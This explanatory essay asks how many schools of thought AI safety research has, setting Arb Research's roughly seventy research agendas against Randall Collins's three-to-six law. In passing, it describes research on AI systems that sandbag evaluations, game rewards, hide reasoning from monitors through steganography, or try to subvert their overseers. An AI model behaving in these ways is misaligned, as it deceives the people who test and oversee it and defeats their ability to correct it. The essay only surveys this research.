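# How many schools of thought does AI alignment have? Research agendas, rival schools and how to count them

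## Why one field gets two very different counts

Technical AI safety is research that aims to keep AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field's public work into about seventy research agendas. The sociologist Randall Collins traced chains of masters and pupils for *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). He found that whenever an intellectual field produces new ideas, between three and six such chains link its creative figures to the next generation.

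Each of those chains is roughly a school of thought. If an agenda is one too, AI safety has more than ten times as many schools as Collins thinks a field can sustain. In that case, either most of them will die out or merge, or he is wrong about fields like this one. If an agenda is something else, the difference between the two counts may mean very little. Doctoral students choosing a topic would want to know which is true, and so would funders.

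### What people in the field do

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is the best-known part of technical AI safety, but not the only part. Researchers who work on control, for instance, assume that a system may be trying to subvert its overseers, and they look for procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway.

Most of the people in the field train models to behave. They take a language model that has learned to predict text and adjust it until it gives the answers they want. Arb Research put the workforce for this at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense", most of them in the AI companies' own teams. One recent technique is inoculation prompting. A model that learns one mild form of misbehaviour in training may become more likely to misbehave in general, so researchers instruct it during training to misbehave in that mild way. They hope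 the model will then associate the behaviour with the instruction and stop when the instruction is removed.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A neural network turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. In sparse coding, researchers rewrite each list as a combination of a few "features". If the method works, each feature stands for one concept that a person can name.

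Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Some look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because a model that can tell a test from real use might hide a dangerous ability during the test. In a study that Arb Research lists, Cameron Tice and colleagues injected noise into sandbagging models to bring out their hidden abilities. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see what they can make it do, is closely related to evaluation.

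Theoretical alignment research doesn't require experiments on a model. The standard example is agent foundations, where researchers use mathematics and philosophy to look for exact definitions of agency, optimisation and rational decision before anyone has to rely on them. A typical question in this area is how an aligned system that can rewrite itself could become unaligned, and what would prevent that.

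Multi-agent research studies groups of AI systems, sometimes together with people, while most other safety research studies one model at a time. For example, Anna Stephenson and colleagues compared the collective behaviour of language models with that of humans.

These kinds of work differ greatly in size. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, classifies 34.9% of them as interpretability, 19.3% as red-teaming and 18.2% as alignment training, leaving just over a quarter for everything else. The sample favours some kinds of work, since 97.1% of the papers came from machine-learning and language-processing venues, so it would probably miss a theorist who publishes in forum posts. Even so, a list of seventy agendas gives one line each to agendas of very different sizes.

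### Agenda, school, camp and cluster

The economics department of a large university will do for a comparison.

A research agenda in AI safety is a line of work that several papers or people share through a method, an aim or a set of collaborators. It is most like a project in an economics department, such as running auction experiments, collecting data on minimum wages or building a model of inflation. A big department might normally have seventy projects under way. They start when somebody gets a grant, and they stop when the money runs out or the question is exhausted. Agendas can be tight or very loose. Arb Research counts the AI company Anthropic's "very coherent" work on circuits, the working parts inside a model, as one agenda. It also counts "iterative alignment", the everyday practice of training a model, looking at its output and training it again, which has no leader and whose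 practitioners hardly think of themselves as a group.

The same department has Keynesians and monetarists. Each group learned from earlier teachers, thinks the other is wrong about how an economy works, and wants its own students to get the next job. Each is a school in Collins's sense, a chain of teachers and pupils that defends a distinct position against rivals and recruits successors. One department is very unlikely to have seventy such schools.

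The encyclopedia article *Sociology, Schools in* describes a looser, "weak sense" of the word, in which a school is a set of scholars with the same general way of looking at reality, whether or not they have ever met. This is close to what most people mean by a school of thought, and it makes schools far easier to find, because a reader only has to notice a resemblance. But Collins's rule is about chains of people, so a count of schools in the weak sense would neither support nor undermine it, whether the count came out at five or fifty.

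Now suppose the university asks its economists whether the government should raise the minimum wage. Those who answer yes form a camp, a group whose members take the same stated position on a disputed question. They may come from different schools and have no project in common. AI safety has camps too, such as those over how hard alignment will be. Much of the everyday training work assumes a hopeful answer, that dangerous abilities are harder to build than the means to align them, while control researchers plan for the worst case. A person can hold either view without having had a teacher who held it or doing any research.

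Finally, a computer program could sort the department's publications into clusters, which are groups that an algorithm finds in texts, citations, co-authorships or survey answers. One cluster may match the monetarists, while another may contain six people who happen to use the same dataset. The program's output doesn't show which kind of group each cluster is, so a person has to check. Arb Research tried automated clustering on its own collection, thought the results were poor, and stayed with categories drawn up by hand. When it doesn't matter whether a group is a school, a camp or a cluster, "faction" is a convenient word for all three.

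### An inference that nobody seems to have published

Collins calls his rule the law of small numbers, a name unrelated to the statistical fallacy of trusting small samples. He restates the rule in his essay *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2020), writing that creative periods typically have three or more recognisably different positions but rarely as many as six, and that a field under a single dominant position is stagnant. His evidence comes from philosophers and other intellectuals over more than two thousand years.

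Nobody appears to have applied the rule to AI safety in print. The closest text is You On AI Field Guide's *Attention Space (Collins)*, a machine-written glossary entry on engineering teams and classrooms that use AI tools. It does not cover safety research and is not an authoritative source on Collins.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a body of people with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and ask how its members maintain it through means such as forums and career programmes. This approach yields one group, whereas Arb Research counts seventy agendas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on this ethnography to warn of monoculture, because people who rely on close networks and on one another's reputations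 may end up thinking alike. Nothing in the idea of an epistemic community rules out several rival schools arguing within it, using the same forums and jargon. The existence of such a community is therefore not enough to conclude, following Collins, that the field has a single school and is stagnant.

The prediction that seventy agendas must shrink to a handful of schools is an inference from Collins's theory, not a finding of his about AI. It assumes that agendas are the sort of thing he counted, that enough time has passed for his rule to apply, that the field is a single arena, and that it is the kind of field the rule covers. Any of these assumptions could be false, and each would then explain the gap in a different way.

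### Four explanations of the gap

One number may be a count of agendas and the other a count of schools. A department with four traditions can easily hold seventy projects, and four schools might hold seventy agendas in the same way. Both numbers would then be right, and the difference between them would not help predict which agendas survive.

Counts of the field change greatly with the unit counted, which supports this explanation. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 forum post that draws on a table of 323 documented events, has 18 "directions" and groups 17 of them into four families: foundations and strategy, technical safety, governance and infrastructure, and the growth of AI capabilities. Arb Research's review leaves out most governance work and all general capabilities work. Four would fit Collins's account, but these families are not schools, since people in governance do not generally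 train students to refute interpretability research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the field even more coarsely, into a few broad areas such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems, and a single team could work on both of those at the same time.

Counts also differ because people draw the field's outer boundary in different places. On the simplest account, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that this account fits badly with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. A wider boundary includes more agendas, and perhaps more schools.

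Another explanation is that the field is too young for Collins's rule to apply. The rule concerns positions that last from one generation to the next, not all the positions people defend in a given year, and *The Sociology of Philosophies* puts a generation at about thirty-three years. The earliest events in *A genealogy of AI safety* date from 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford, so by that measure AI safety has not yet completed its first generation. Collins also allows for exceptional periods in which more than six schools exist at once, after which several fail to attract new followers and die out in the next generation. On this explanation, seventy would be a fair count of a crowded beginning, and three to six would be a forecast for the late 2030s and beyond. Thirty-three years may not be the right measure for this field, however.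 A machine learning supervisor can train several cohorts of students in a third of that time, and if students become teachers sooner, the number of schools should start to fall sooner too.

AI safety may also be several arenas under one name. Collins's limit applies to what he calls an attention space, the shared arena in which members of a field notice, argue with and remember one another. Someone who extracts sparse features from a network's activations may never read a theorem about self-modifying agents, let alone attack it. If specialists ignore one another this much, each specialty has room for its own three to six schools, and the field's total can be much higher than six without breaking the rule. But separate arenas can explain only so much on their own. If every agenda were a school, seventy agendas would need at least twelve arenas at six schools each, or twenty-four at three each,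 which is a lot for a field that Ahmed and colleagues could describe as one community.

Or the rule may not hold for this kind of field. Collins himself treats the natural sciences since about 1600 as a partial exception. He argues that scientists still split into a few positions at the front of research, but soon agree on older questions and move on, because reputation goes to whoever makes the next discovery, not to the defender of an old doctrine. Schools have little chance to form when disputes end that quickly. Much of technical AI safety looks like this kind of work. In *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics. But a metric ends a dispute only when both sides accept it, and agent foundations, where there is often nothing to measure yet, is more like the philosophy Collins studied. To the extent that the field resembles a fast-moving science, three to six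 is the misleading count, and dozens of agendas could come and go without a school forming.

Some of these explanations could be true at the same time. The seventy agendas might belong to a few schools in each of two or three arenas, and the field might be too young for anyone to say which schools will last.

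## What the surveys count as a research agenda

The figure of about seventy agendas comes from the third annual edition of the Shallow Review, which Arb Research published in December 2025. The review is a directory meant to show newcomers their options and the standard criticisms of each, and to help everyone else find a half-remembered paper or the right person to ask. The team calls it shallow because they don't specialise in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry.

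Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research* records a modest grant of $5,000 for updating the 2023 edition. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded the 2025 edition, and many entries name it as a funder of the research they describe. The team was therefore mapping a field that its own funder helps to shape, though this is not evidence of bias.

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October. If Arb Research keeps to its usual schedule, one isn't due before December, though a team member told a reader that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

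### From 3,300 links to seventy agendas

The team explains its procedure in *Methodology*, a page on the review's website. The review covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. The team took every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by any of about 120 AI safety researchers. It added all posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all posts filed under "AI" on LessWrong, the larger discussion site connected to it. The rest came from other people's link collections, conference pages and a year of Twitter.

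Somebody had to choose the 120 names, and so decide who counts as an AI safety researcher, before the sorting began. Someone who isn't on the list and describes the same problems in different words would be easy to miss.

Early on, the team drafted a taxonomy from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they had collected. So the seventy agendas partly depend on the earlier list. A line of work that had an entry in 2024 was probably more likely to get one in 2025 than work that nobody had named yet.

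When they had about 300 links and the pile was growing fast, they wrote software to gather and sort more, which brought the total to about 3,300 candidates. A language model filtered out irrelevant links and gave the others a provisional agenda. It missed things systematically, so people went through everything that survived the filter, reclassified it, and added many more papers by hand. About 800 links reached the published review. (The same page also gives lower figures, about 700 links out of "2000+", which may come from an earlier stage of the work.)

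The team then divided up the agendas and wrote the entries. They asked ten friends in the field to review the draft of about 80 pages, then edited it and asked fifty technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

Most entries follow the same template. The entry on steganography, the hiding of secret information in ordinary-looking text, for example, begins with a one-sentence summary and a "theory of change", which is that a model able to hide its reasoning could get past the people monitoring it. It names two researchers, lists five outputs, and cites one criticism, that models' written reasoning is already so unfaithful that hidden messages hardly matter. It estimates the workforce at one to ten full-time equivalents. The entry on reverse-engineering neural networks follows the same template but estimates 100 to 200 people.

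The published review has 74 entries with their own lists of outputs, not counting the separate entries for companies, so "about seventy" is a fair description. Two hours is little time for the larger entries, such as red-teaming, whose 57 outputs would get about two minutes each.

### Method, aim or people

The team's criteria in *Methodology* are "Similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so a line of work needs to meet only one of the three to get an entry. Each criterion used alone would produce a different list.

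Sparse coding counts as an agenda because of its method. Its 44 outputs all involve breaking activations into features, but some apply this to models that process images, some use it to remove knowledge from a model, and some test whether it works at all. The researchers don't belong to one group either, since the entry lists the funders as "everyone, roughly".

Some agendas would merge if they were sorted only by method. Activation engineering and inference-time steering have entries in different parts of the review, although both can involve changing a model's activations (its internal numbers) while it runs. The entries on lie detectors and on extracting latent knowledge (what a model represents internally but doesn't state) share several papers, because researchers in both areas train simple detectors on activations.

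Unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, counts as one agenda because its researchers share an aim. Their techniques differ so much that the team had to divide the outputs into mostly black-box work, mostly white-box work and interventions during pre-training, so unlearning would not be a single item on a list of methods.

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) regroups the same agendas by aim alone, under thirteen problems taken from a list that the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. The largest group has 29 agendas that might help with the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations. A group of 26 might help prevent a superintelligent system from fooling its human supervisors. One problem, that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to check, has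 no agendas. The other twelve groups overlap heavily, since their totals add up to 128.

These assignments are the team's best guesses about what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded. The thirteen problems also come from one view of the field, which the page calls "orthodox", so agendas with other aims fit them badly. Someone who mainly wants AI systems to respect cultural differences would probably list different problems. But any list of problems is likely to have far fewer than seventy entries, because many methods can serve one aim.

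The entry for the company AE Studio groups research by employer. It is headed "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", and its summary describes the work as "agenda-agnostic", even though the entry appears in a list of agendas. About fifteen people work on the project, and its three outputs are a paper on making a model represent itself and others in similar ways, one on the "momentum" of language models, and one on models that report subjective experience. The papers share no obvious method, and their only common aim is to find good ideas that others have overlooked.

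A list based only on people would mostly be a list of teams. The entry for Anthropic lists thirteen safety teams, most of them with a head. Iterative alignment and sparse coding would each be split from a single agenda into a group at each company. The list might well have more than seventy entries, and it would change whenever a company reorganised.

Collins counted chains of people, so the list of teams would be closest to what he meant, although a team with a head is still far from being a school. Most of the seventy agendas in the actual review are united by a technique, a purpose or researchers who know each other, but a few have none of these. "Other evals", "Other interpretability" and "Other corrigibility" (corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) hold work that didn't fit elsewhere, 48 outputs in total.

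### A tree with overlapping branches

Arb Research arranged the agendas as a tree, with broad headings that divide into narrower ones. Each item has only one place in an ordinary classification tree, such as the one biologists use for species, but Arb Research let people and papers appear under several agendas.

A paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, describes a training method that discourages models from making multi-step plans to game their rewards. The review lists it under Google DeepMind, under the use of existing models to align later ones, and under "mild optimisation", which covers attempts to make systems settle for good-enough results. All three placements are reasonable, but adding up the entries' outputs or staff estimates would not give a total for the field, because it would count the same papers and people repeatedly.

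Neel Nanda and colleagues wrote an essay in favour of a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, in which researchers use simple tools on concrete safety problems and don't insist on a complete account of how a model works. Arb Research lists the essay both as one of Google DeepMind's outputs and as a criticism of reverse engineering. The tree puts pragmatic interpretability and reverse engineering side by side as two kinds of white-box work. Only the list of critiques shows that supporters of one are arguing against the other.

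The team also changed the number of branches as it worked. It reports "many local changes", especially splits and mergers, but gives no rule for when to divide an agenda, which leaves much to its judgment. In the evaluations section, deception, scheming and sandbagging each have an entry, although the review describes scheming as a form of deception and names sandbagging in its description of deception research. Red-teaming remained one agenda, even though it has far more outputs than those three combined. The team warns that the taxonomy is specific to 2025 and will need to change in later years.

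The biggest change from 2024 is that the top-level division now sorts research by what it examines rather than by what it aims to achieve. The division used to be between "control" (stopping models from misbehaving) and "understanding" (finding out how they work). It is now between black-box safety, which works mainly with a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box safety, which looks at its internal workings.

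The new division also has awkward cases. Unlearning is listed under black-box safety, though some of it is white-box work, and white-box safety includes some black-box lie detectors. The two headings cover only 39 of the 74 entries. The other 35 come under theory, multi-agent research, evaluations, safety by construction, or getting AI to solve the problem. Evaluations have their own heading because, the team says, the subject is "so massive".

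The team also says that the agendas are "in general less charisma-based and more about solution type" than in 2024. Some earlier entries were named after a laboratory or an organisation. In 2025 entries are more often named after a technique or a problem, and the people are listed further down under "Some names". This makes the directory more useful to a student who has heard of activation engineering but doesn't know who does it. It also makes schools harder to identify, because a list organised around leaders gives at least a first idea of who follows whom.

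### What 800 links can and cannot show

The first edition of the review, in 2023, had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. The team gives two reasons for the rise: "We looked harder and the field has grown." The increase in links therefore doesn't show that the field more than doubled in a year.

Most of the jump in links probably came from the new software and the wider search. The team thinks the field is growing at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have become about 360 in 2025, and the other 440 or so would be the result of looking harder. This is only a rough guess, because the team doesn't explain what the 20% measures, and papers may well increase faster than people. The number of links is a poor measure of the field's growth. It also doesn't show how many agendas the field has, since a better search can add links to an old entry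 as easily as it can create a new one.

The review covers only "technical AGI safety", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Besides governance, the team excludes the deliberate misuse of AI, society's resilience to accidents, the rights of AI systems, general tests of ability, and work close to policy or products, such as technical standards and secure data centres. The review doesn't apply these exclusions strictly. It has an entry on whether models contain knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons, which mostly concerns misuse, and another on capability evaluations, with 34 outputs.

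The team also left out private work, such as ideas that circulate in shared documents and chat groups, and used only public information, mainly papers and blog posts. It lists active organisations that published nothing during the year at the bottom of the page, without full entries. The team says it tried to include early ideas that are hard to explain but mostly failed, and largely captured "things you can write a paper on already". A new approach with five enthusiasts and no paper would therefore not raise the count, even if it later proved important.

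The survey also covers criticism poorly. The team looked for critiques of each agenda by following citations and links, but it generally ignored arguments on social networks and says its coverage is probably still "severely lacking". Schools in Collins's sense define themselves against rivals, so a source that records few of the field's disputes may make the field look more like a collection of parallel projects than it is.

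Soon after publication, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out plain errors in the company's entry. The three outputs it listed had invented titles, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that didn't seem to exist and had an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made all this up and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

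Arb Research corrected the entry, which now lists three real papers and no critique. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the post, the team replied that they had written the review entirely themselves, and pointed to their notes on their use of language models. According to those notes, they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The tasks included final formatting, which may be where the titles went wrong. Nobody seems to have checked all the other entries for the same fault.

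Smaller errors remain. The red-teaming entry lists a paper on models as insider threats and an auditing tool called Petri twice each, so its total of 57 is at least two too high. None of these mistakes changes the number of agendas, and AE Studio's entry had three outputs both before and after the correction. But the mistakes are a reason to check any single title before relying on it and to treat the number of outputs as approximate.

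### Lists with other purposes

Others have divided the same field for different reasons and reached very different totals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has four main areas, which its contents page divides into thirteen numbered parts. The areas follow the life of an AI system: assessing its risks, building it, controlling it once it is running, and preparing society for failures that happen anyway.

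Its purpose is to set out points of broad agreement. The organisers drafted it from earlier reports and frameworks, sent the draft to a steering committee and all the conference participants, and revised it several times. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. This process favours broad headings, since a company, a government institute and a university can more easily agree that control matters than agree on a particular way to achieve it.

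The 2025 version had three main areas. The organisers added a fourth, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. The addition reflects a change in emphasis and did not require a new group of researchers to form. The document also regroups its priorities for policymakers under seven headings, including child safety, cyber misuse and AI agents in the economy. A reader could therefore get a count of four, seven or thirteen from the same document, written by the same contributors.

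Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists research areas for a different reason, to invite applications for funding. It offered about $40 million over five months for work in the areas where the foundation and its technical advisers thought research would do the most good. According to the announcement on the forums, there were twenty-one areas. The foundation invited both experts and people who had barely thought about the topics to apply, so an area could be on the list with hardly anyone working in it. Arb Research, by contrast, gives a full entry only to work that has produced something public.

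Such a list can also help create the agendas that later surveys find. If the foundation pays ten teams to work in an area where nobody worked before, they will publish papers, and the next surveyor will reasonably count the area as an agenda.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a single postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, warns that it is probably biased towards the areas its author knew best. Lists by larger teams are likely to have the same bias, because a team knows more areas but still has to decide which ones to divide finely.

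Arb Research's review lists the foundation's call twice among the year's outputs, once under capability evaluations and once, with a different title, under red-teaming. The twenty-one areas that the foundation wanted to fund therefore appear as two of the review's 800 links.

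## What Collins means by a school and why he expects three to six

Collins counts groups that still attract pupils after their founders have retired or died, whereas Arb Research counts work published within a particular twelve-month period.

According to Collins's law, which the sociologist Peter Baehr (1999) quotes in a review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, an "argumentative community" has "in the order of three to six" schools "which reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations".

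A school reproduces itself when its pupils become teachers and find pupils of their own. A circle that breaks up when its members retire doesn't count, however much it published. Collins later said that the law applies to networks that keep reproducing themselves for more than thirty years. The argumentative community consists of the people who know one another's positions well enough to attack them. The phrase "in the order of" makes the range approximate, so a seventh school wouldn't refute the law, but twenty schools would.

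The clearest example comes from Hellenistic Greece, which for several centuries had four main schools: Plato's Academy, the Aristotelians, the Stoics and the Epicureans. According to *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, these were organisations with property and a steady income. They had the same arguments generation after generation and refined their doctrines without giving them up.

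But members of a chain don't have to agree with each other, so a common teacher is not enough to put two people in one school. Collins thinks the ablest pupils of a famous teacher usually attack the teacher, because nobody notices a pupil who only repeats what the teacher said. Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger both had links to the neo-Kantian teacher Heinrich Rickert. By the 1930s Carnap was a logical positivist and Heidegger an existentialist, and each movement thought the other's philosophy was meaningless.

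Collins drew these links for 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers in Asia and the West, and ranked them by the number of pages they get in histories of philosophy. Lundberg (2014), in *Philosophical Thought and Its Existential Basis*, reproduces his figures for ancient Greece. The eight most important philosophers had on average 3.8 links to known predecessors and contemporaries and 4.0 to known pupils. The 237 minor figures had 0.7 and 0.4. This fits Collins's view that great thinkers come from the middle of a network. But people also record the friends and pupils of a famous philosopher more carefully, and some minor figures are known only because they studied with somebody important. The averages don't show how much these two effects change the difference.

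### Why at least three

A new idea usually gets attention by denying something that other people believe. If everyone in a field holds the same position, nobody denies anything, and scholars write commentaries on the classics instead. A creative field therefore needs at least two positions.

Once there are two positions, someone can create a third by trying to reconcile them or by saying that both are wrong. In another review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Ralph Schroeder gives the example of scepticism, which has appeared repeatedly in different civilisations, but only where there were fuller doctrines to doubt. Late medieval Europe had the minimum of three schools: the Thomists, Scotists and nominalists. Each controlled universities where the others could not teach.

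The lower limit is easy to believe, partly because it is nearly true by definition. Collins accepts that one school can dominate a field for centuries, but he says such a field is not creative. By creativity he largely means change that comes from opposing what others think. A field with only one school would be evidence against him only if it also produced important new ideas.

### Why rarely more than six

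The upper limit exists because attention is scarce. A position needs allies to spread it and pupils to carry it on, and they have to notice it first. With up to about six positions, each can find followers and still look different from the rest. When there are more, people start to see a new position as a variation on one they already know. Pupils go to the schools they have heard of, and the others have nobody to take over when their teachers die.

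Collins thinks that small differences in attention grow over a career. People who get noticed gain what he calls emotional energy, a lasting mixture of confidence and enthusiasm, which makes them work harder and get noticed more. People whose colleagues ignore them lose heart, and may leave the field or settle for applying a prominent theory to a narrow subject. Collins gives the example of someone who stops trying to rival Foucault and becomes a Foucault scholar. That decision removes a potential school and adds a member to an existing one.

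Crowding also encourages two kinds of thinker who reduce the number of positions. Sceptics reject them all, and if they persuade enough people, the old disputes lose their audience. Synthesisers combine several positions into one system, as Aristotle did.

None of this explains why the limit is six. Scarce attention would produce some limit, but it might just as well be four or fifteen. *The Law of Small Numbers* (2007), a blog post sympathetic to Collins, calls the law one of the most important and least explained points in his theory. Its author guesses that people can keep track of only about six positions opposed to their own.

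A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in April 1999 defended the upper limit in much the same way, arguing that philosophers busy with their own ideas can be expected to know two or three rival positions well enough to answer them. Bertrand Russell argued with the idealists, and later with Henri Bergson and the pragmatists, but showed no awareness of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology.

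This is a sensible account of what one person can manage, but it doesn't by itself limit how many schools a field can have. If there were twelve schools and the members of each knew only their three nearest rivals, nobody would have too much to follow and all twelve might survive. Collins's argument therefore also requires that people pay attention to the same few rivals. That may well have been true in Athens or at a single university, where everyone could hear the same debates, but it is less obvious for a field scattered across many places.

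### Schopenhauer's wait for a place

Hardly anyone paid attention when Arthur Schopenhauer lectured at the University of Berlin in 1820. He had good reason to expect success, because he had studied under Johann Gottlieb Fichte, one of the leading German Idealists, and the Idealist circle around Goethe had supported him. But G. W. F. Hegel was lecturing in Berlin at the same time, and people were coming to see him as the philosopher who had completed the Idealist movement.

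Schopenhauer's central idea was that the reality behind appearances is will. Collins thinks this could have been the basis of a distinct position, but Kant, Fichte, Schelling, Schleiermacher and Hegel already had schools of followers, which in Collins's terms left no slot for Schopenhauer. Readers took him for another version of Fichte.

In the 1850s and 1860s, philosophers turned against Hegel and Schelling's philosophy of nature. This made room for other philosophers, and Schopenhauer lived long enough to benefit. Richard Wagner and Friedrich Nietzsche became his followers, and their fame kept later readers interested in him. Schopenhauer had published his main idea decades earlier, so he gained attention because the competition had changed, not because his argument had improved.

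The story illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence for a limit of three to six. Collins infers that the places were full in 1820 from Schopenhauer's failure, and that some had opened by the 1850s from his success. Another possible explanation is that readers wanted an optimistic philosophy in 1820 but not in 1860. To decide between these explanations, a historian would have to find other well-connected philosophers who tried to start schools in each period, including those who never succeeded. Collins himself remarks, in another context, that scholars rarely write biographies of the unsuccessful.

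### Strong schools split, weak schools unite

The number of schools can stay stable while the schools themselves change. Collins thinks the schools in a field change mainly when its sources of support change. A war, a reform or a new market affects the monasteries, universities or publishers that give intellectuals a living. The winning side then has more places to fill than it has intellectual positions, while the losing side has too few places for the positions it holds.

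Schools that become dominant tend to split. The German Idealists led the university reforms around 1800, which created posts for professors who did original research. They took over German philosophy and then divided it among themselves. Schelling and Hegel had been at school together, but Schelling ended up defending a conservative religious idealism against Hegel. The existentialists around Jean-Paul Sartre became the centre of French intellectual life after the Second World War, but Sartre, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Albert Camus soon quarrelled, supposedly over politics. Collins thinks they would have had to separate anyway, since each needed an independent reputation.

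Schools that are losing ground tend to unite. The followers of Thomas Aquinas and of Duns Scotus had been enemies for centuries when Francisco Suárez combined their doctrines in the early seventeenth century. By then Descartes and other thinkers outside the universities were making both schools look out of date. In medieval India, Buddhist philosophers likewise combined rival doctrines as their monastic universities lost funding, while the Hindu philosophers who were replacing them divided into new camps.

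If this is right, a merger may mean only that two groups have lost their support, and a sudden increase in factions may mean that money and jobs are arriving. Anyone who expects AI safety's agendas to merge would need to consider whether the field is losing support or gaining it. Collins also thinks that criticism alone rarely destroys a school with secure support. Its members can adjust a few doctrines and keep the rest, as the Stoics and Epicureans did for centuries.

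Collins's examples are persuasive about particular episodes, but he chose them knowing the outcome. A fair test would start with a list of funding changes and check how often splits and mergers followed.

### Each specialty has its own limit

Because Collins counts every field, discipline and specialty as a separate attention space, researchers who can't find a place in the main dispute can get round the limit by forming a new specialty with its own journals, jobs and leading figures. This also reduces conflict, at least until someone from one specialty interferes in another. After the discovery of the structure of DNA, James Watson tried to reform Harvard's biology department and told the traditional field biologists that they were outdated. In Collins's account, they responded by building a new subdiscipline, ecology.

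The law is harder to test for the same reason. Finding twelve schools in a discipline doesn't refute the law, because Collins can answer that the discipline contains two or three attention spaces. He might be right, but if people draw the borders between attention spaces only after counting the schools, they can make almost any number fit.

Collins suggests a way to find the borders between schools before counting them. Insiders care about the same puzzles and find outside work uninteresting or irrelevant. An observer could draw the borders by looking at which groups bother to refute each other.

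### How far Collins thinks the law reaches

Collins is most confident that the law holds in philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* he makes only a partial exception for modern science, and says that anatomy, astronomy and medicine followed the law until about 1600. He was more cautious in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, first published in 2002, where he set aside how far the natural sciences reach consensus, and what kind of organisation produces it, as a "complicated question".

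The same essay notes that disputes over who discovered something first help to tell the two kinds of field apart. Scientists and mathematicians often have such disputes, which are possible only when they agree that there was a discovery. Philosophers have few because they seldom agree that anyone has discovered anything.

Collins has also called his number laws "primitive" and said they need to take more account of time. He doesn't claim that three to six is the limit over a few years. There were many more than six makers of personal computers in the 1980s, and political movements often begin with many small contenders. He mentions revolutionary and paramilitary movements that took ten to fifteen years to go from many competitors to a single dominant one, such as the Bolsheviks. He expects some version of the law to hold in art, music and literature, though perhaps with a different upper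 limit.

Severe conflict is another exception. Collins finds that when serious fighting starts, the gangs or armies in an area form two sides, however many of them there are. People in politics tend to do the same in a crisis, dropping their other disagreements or allying with former enemies. He admits that nobody has explained this well, and suggests that fighting is too confusing for people to follow more than one fight at once.

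Intellectuals can be drawn into political conflict too. In medieval China, Taoists, Confucians and Buddhists sometimes debated at court, and the ruler could confiscate the losers' temples. A field caught up in such a fight may seem to have two sides even if it has four schools, so someone counting camps during a public crisis could easily miscount the schools.

The evidence in *The Sociology of Philosophies* stops around 1935, because Collins thinks only later generations can judge the importance of recent thinkers. Universities have grown enormously since then. Baehr reports Collins's figure of more than a million publications a year in the natural sciences alone, and his complaint that schools and sub-schools have multiplied until there is no longer a centre where they all argue. Collins regards this as a kind of stagnation.

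Collins could be right, but his reading makes the law hard to refute with any modern field. He can count a field with four schools as confirmation and say that a field with thirty has lost its centre. Thirty schools would count against the law only if they lasted for two generations and kept producing ideas that later thinkers found worth arguing about.

### What the critics say about the evidence

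A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suspected that Collins's upper limit came from the traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, which each name six classical schools. The reviewer also noted that modern Western philosophy has usually had no more than three schools in any one country or language. Collins has other cases, including the four Greek schools, so his law doesn't depend on the two lists. But if scholars grouped the Indian and Chinese traditions into six schools each long afterwards, the lists are poor evidence that six was the most that could survive.

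A similar problem affects most of the material. Fuller (2000), in *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy*, points out that Collins's main database is a set of histories written by professional philosophers in the twentieth century. Fuller complains that Collins repeats the profession's view of itself, for instance by ranking logic and metaphysics above ethics. Relying on these histories is also a problem for the law of small numbers. Historians have to fit a period into a chapter, usually by describing a few schools, so Collins may have found a limit on how many schools historians like to describe.

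Collins used detailed histories as well as short ones, and his lists include more than 2,000 minor figures whom most philosophers have never heard of. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Collins's rankings mostly reasonable but objected to some, such as Herbert Spencer's high place. This reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because a historian can mention hundreds of people and still arrange them in five groups.

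Collins would probably go further and say that a forgotten school really did fail, so leaving it out is not a mistake. He measures creativity by how far ideas travel across generations, and he rejects the idea that there are great thinkers whom everybody forgot. This is consistent, but it limits what the law can predict. Schopenhauer would have counted as a failure in 1840 and as a major philosopher in 1870 for the same book. The law covers only the schools that get remembered, and people at the time may have defended many more distinct positions.

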